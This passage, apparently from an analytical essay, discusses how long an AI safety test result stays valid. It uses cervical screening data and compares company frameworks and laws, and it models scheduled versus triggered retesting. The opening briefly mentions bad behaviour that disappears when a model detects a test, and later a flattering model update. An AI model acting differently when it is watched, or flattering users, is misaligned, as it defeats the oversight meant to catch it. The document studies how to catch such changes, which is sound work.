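Monthly tests would reduce the first term to less than 0.1 per cent, but the second would still be 1 per cent, and the team would need a different test to reduce it. For an AI assistant, the second term would include failures in a language that nobody tests and bad behaviour that disappears whenever the model detects a test.

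Medical researchers can directly measure how long a negative result remains reliable by following people who had one. In 2008, Joakim Dillner and colleagues combined data on 24,295 women from seven European studies of cervical screening. Among women with a negative smear test, in which a laboratory looks for abnormal cells, 0.51 per cent had severe precancerous changes or cancer within three years, and 0.97 per cent within six. Among women with a negative test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the figure was 0.27 per cent within six years.

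A negative HPV test was at least as reassuring after six years as a negative smear was after three, though the margins of error overlap. The researchers concluded that six years between HPV tests would be safe. The HPV test gives an earlier warning because HPV causes nearly all cervical cancers and the infection usually appears years before the cancer.

These percentages include both disease that the test missed and disease that began afterwards. A patient can decide when to have the next test without knowing which is which. Researchers could collect the same kind of data on AI by retesting a few hundred assistants three, six and twelve months after they passed a safety test. The share that failed at each retest would show how long a pass remains reliable, so nobody would need to estimate a change rate first.

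### What the rules for AI require

Current AI rules don't calculate intervals in any of these ways. They mostly set round numbers, such as six months or a year, or list changes that require new work.

The companies' own rules are voluntary and concern the most severe risks, such as help making biological weapons. They include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to these risks.

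The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and its code of practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the leading developers.

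| Rules | Clock | Changes that require new work | Who decides | Can old results count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of a significantly riskier one | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Yes, the company can assess similar models together if it justifies this |
| OpenAI | None | New frontier models, major new features, unexpectedly large gains in capability | An internal safety group, in unclear cases | Usually, for variants of a model without dangerous capabilities |
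| Google DeepMind | Regular tests, no fixed interval | A score that reaches an early warning level | Internal safety councils | Yes, until the next test |
| EU code of practice | Updated report every 6 months for a company's most capable models | Material changes in the model or its use, serious incidents, better testing methods | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Yes, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" |
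| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Certificates last at most 4 or 5 years, where the system needs one | A "substantial modification" | The provider, subject to regulators | Yes, after changes that the first assessment covered |
| FDA change control plans | None | Significant changes outside the approved plan | The FDA approves the plan and the manufacturer applies it | Yes, after planned changes that pass the agreed tests |
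| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | A new or "substantially modified" model | The developer, which has to explain how it judges this | Not specified |

Some of these deadlines apply to a report or an audit, neither of which has to include a new test. Anthropic's risk reports cover its public models as they were on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The policy requires test results for each model but sets no maximum age for them, so a July report could rely on a test from January. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows the law and has adequate internal controls, so a developer could pass in a year when its assistant became much worse at refusing harmful requests.

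Anthropic used to test its models at set intervals. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval from three months to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The company said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

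Testing less often can find changes sooner on average if each test is more thorough. A thorough test every six months that finds every change leaves a change undetected for an average of three months. A hurried test every three months that independently finds half of the changes leaves one undetected for an average of four and a half months. A February 2026 rewrite of the policy replaced its testing schedule with risk reports.

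The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, similarly called for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Google later dropped these intervals but kept an early warning level, set below the point at which a model would be dangerous, so that a model under that level should not become dangerous before the next test. This is a sensible way to let an old result count for a limited time, as long as the gap between the warning level and the danger point is larger than the progress a model can make between tests.

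OpenAI's framework ties testing entirely to events. It requires testing for every frontier model that the company plans to release, and for major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It also requires testing for an updated model if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. This last condition is hard to apply because a company usually learns about an unexpected increase by testing.

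Under OpenAI's framework, a model fine-tuned or compressed from one below the "High" capability level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. That is reasonable for the severe harms the framework covers, which involve thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because a model that lacks the information needed to make a weapon can't explain how to make one, however readily it complies with requests. The rule is little help to a school that wants to know whether an update has weakened ordinary refusals. The flattering GPT-4o update would not have met the framework's triggers either, since it made the model more agreeable but no more capable of severe harm.

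The framework also covers one kind of change outside the company. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. It promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. Project Naptime's scaffolding, which greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without changing the model, is the sort of development that should lead to a new test.

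The EU's code of practice calls for updates every six months and after certain triggers, but a company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed. The schedule therefore depends partly on the company noticing changes, although the main reason for a fixed schedule is to catch changes nobody noticed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reassess at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

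### Who decides what counts as a material change

Most of these rules depend on an adjective such as "significant", "material" or "substantial", and most let the company interpret it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, requires each large developer to publish how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could choose a lenient standard, but would have to publish it. The act would also prohibit a developer from making misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

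The company that decides when to test also pays for the test, but much of the loss from an undetected change falls on other people. In the cost example, if the company bears only a tenth of the $500,000 yearly loss, its cheapest interval is 11.6 months, although 3.7 months would be best for everyone together. Companies have other reasons to test, since a scandal is expensive and they know more about their systems than a regulator does. But this difference is a good argument for having someone else set the longest permitted interval.

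The FDA's predetermined change control plans let manufacturers settle this question in advance. When a manufacturer applies for approval of a device, it can include a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results count as a pass, and what risks the changes bring. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans, and plans to retrain it on images from new hospitals. The plan might require the retrained version to find at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. If it does, the company can release that version without a new application, but the company can't lower the threshold after seeing the results.

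Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

This approach works best for a single-purpose device whose manufacturer can list the likely changes and measure success. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because a planned change can affect behaviour that nobody thought to include in the plan, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A plan for an assistant would therefore need broad tests after every change, as well as tests of the intended change.

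### Updating a safety case from operating data

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers traditionally finish it before the system goes into service. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose linking the safety case's claims to measurements from daily operation, so that the estimated risk changes as data arrive.

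The paper's example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along a runway. Several safeguards, called barriers, are meant to keep the aircraft from running off the side. One barrier switches off the neural network when the network can no longer judge the aircraft's position, for example because something has covered the runway markings. The following calculation uses invented figures to show how the update works.

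1. Before release, the barrier works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 75 per cent.
2. In service, operators let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts, because this frees the runway sooner. By the original standard, the barrier now fails in 4 of 10 taxiing operations.
3. Adding these results to the earlier ones gives 30 successes in 42 attempts, or 71 per cent.
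4. The same data raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5 to 6.7 per cent.
5. The engineers put both new figures into their model of how accidents happen. The estimated probability of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

Denney and Pai divide the new probability by the approved one and call the result the risk ratio, which here is 1.49. The risk is still in the official category "low", so an inspector who looked only at categories would see no change. If operators also delay the emergency brakes, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and no longer acceptable, even if no aircraft has yet left a runway.

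"Practical drift" is the gradual loosening of safeguards in which each step seems harmless because no accident follows. Plotting the risk ratio over time can reveal the drift. Barriers also fail much more often than accidents happen, so data on barrier failures accumulate faster. When a measurement gets worse, the safety case shows which claim depended on it and so what to retest.

The example also shows how such an update can go wrong. The 32 flight tests were of the original barrier, but operators had since changed how it worked. Combining the two sets of results gives the old tests full weight, which assumes the change made no difference. The reliability estimate from the ten new results alone is 60 per cent, well below the combined 71. Ten results are too few to rely on by themselves, but the old ones should at least count for less.

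The alarm level is also a problem. Denney and Pai suggest that two or fewer failures in ten operations would confirm that the barrier performs as expected. But a barrier that still works 75 per cent of the time has a 47 per cent chance of failing three or more times in ten operations, and the check would then fail to confirm a barrier that hadn't changed. A longer record or a more lenient limit would reduce these false alarms.

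A safety case for the assistant might include the claims that the filter blocks nearly all harmful requests and that the model refuses most of those that get through. The company could check both claims every week by having people or another model read a large enough sample of conversations. In its framework, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. This is a simpler version of the same idea, because a safety case would define that evidence in advance.

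### Using a clock and triggers together

Testing on a fixed schedule can catch changes that nobody noticed. It would have limited how long a fault like Anthropic's routing error could last, if the test was sensitive enough to detect it. But with a change rate of 0.86 per year and a test every 3.7 months, about 77 per cent of the tests would examine a system that had not changed since the last one. Those tests are still somewhat informative, because each one makes a high change rate less plausible.

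Event triggers avoid most of this waste, but only if somebody notices the event and recognises that it matters. The component trigger in Abraham and Bucknall's three-part proposal helps because a company always knows when it has rewritten a system prompt. Triggers based on the size of a change can miss a series of small updates, as with Composer, unless the company compares each update with the last version given the full test.

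The two methods work well together if a cheap detector triggers the unscheduled tests. Suppose a detector costs a few dollars a year and catches 90 per cent of changes almost immediately, and the company runs the full $20,000 test after each alarm. Scheduled tests then only have to find the remaining 10 per cent of changes, so the λ used to set the schedule falls to 0.086.

| Method | Scheduled test every | Scheduled tests, per year | Tests after alarms, per year | Loss from undetected changes, per year | Total |
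|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 3.7 months | $65,600 | none | $65,600 | $131,000 |
| Clock and a detector that catches 63% | 6.0 months | $39,900 | $10,800 | $39,900 | $91,000 |
| Clock and a detector that catches 90% | 11.6 months | $20,700 | $15,500 | $20,700 | $57,000 |

The detector in the second row, from the earlier example, never checks the parts of the assistant where 30 per cent of changes happen, but it still saves about $40,000 a year. Many false alarms would erase the savings, because each one leads to another full test. Four a year would add $80,000, making even the best detector more expensive than the clock alone. Repeating some of the January requests after each alarm, and running the full test only if those results look worse, would avoid most of that expense.

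A fixed schedule also lets a company hold an unwelcome change until the day after a test, so that it goes undetected for the whole interval. The auditor can avoid this by testing on a random day within each period, although an ordinary change then goes undetected slightly longer, for seven twelfths of a period on average instead of half.

Whatever prompts the new test, a failure doesn't show when the change happened. When a laboratory finds that an instrument is out of tolerance, it reviews the measurements made with it since its last good calibration and tells customers if any results may be wrong. Similarly, if the assistant failed in July, the company would have to review the assistant's conversations since January to find out when the refusals weakened and who received harmful answers, which it can do only if it kept those conversations.
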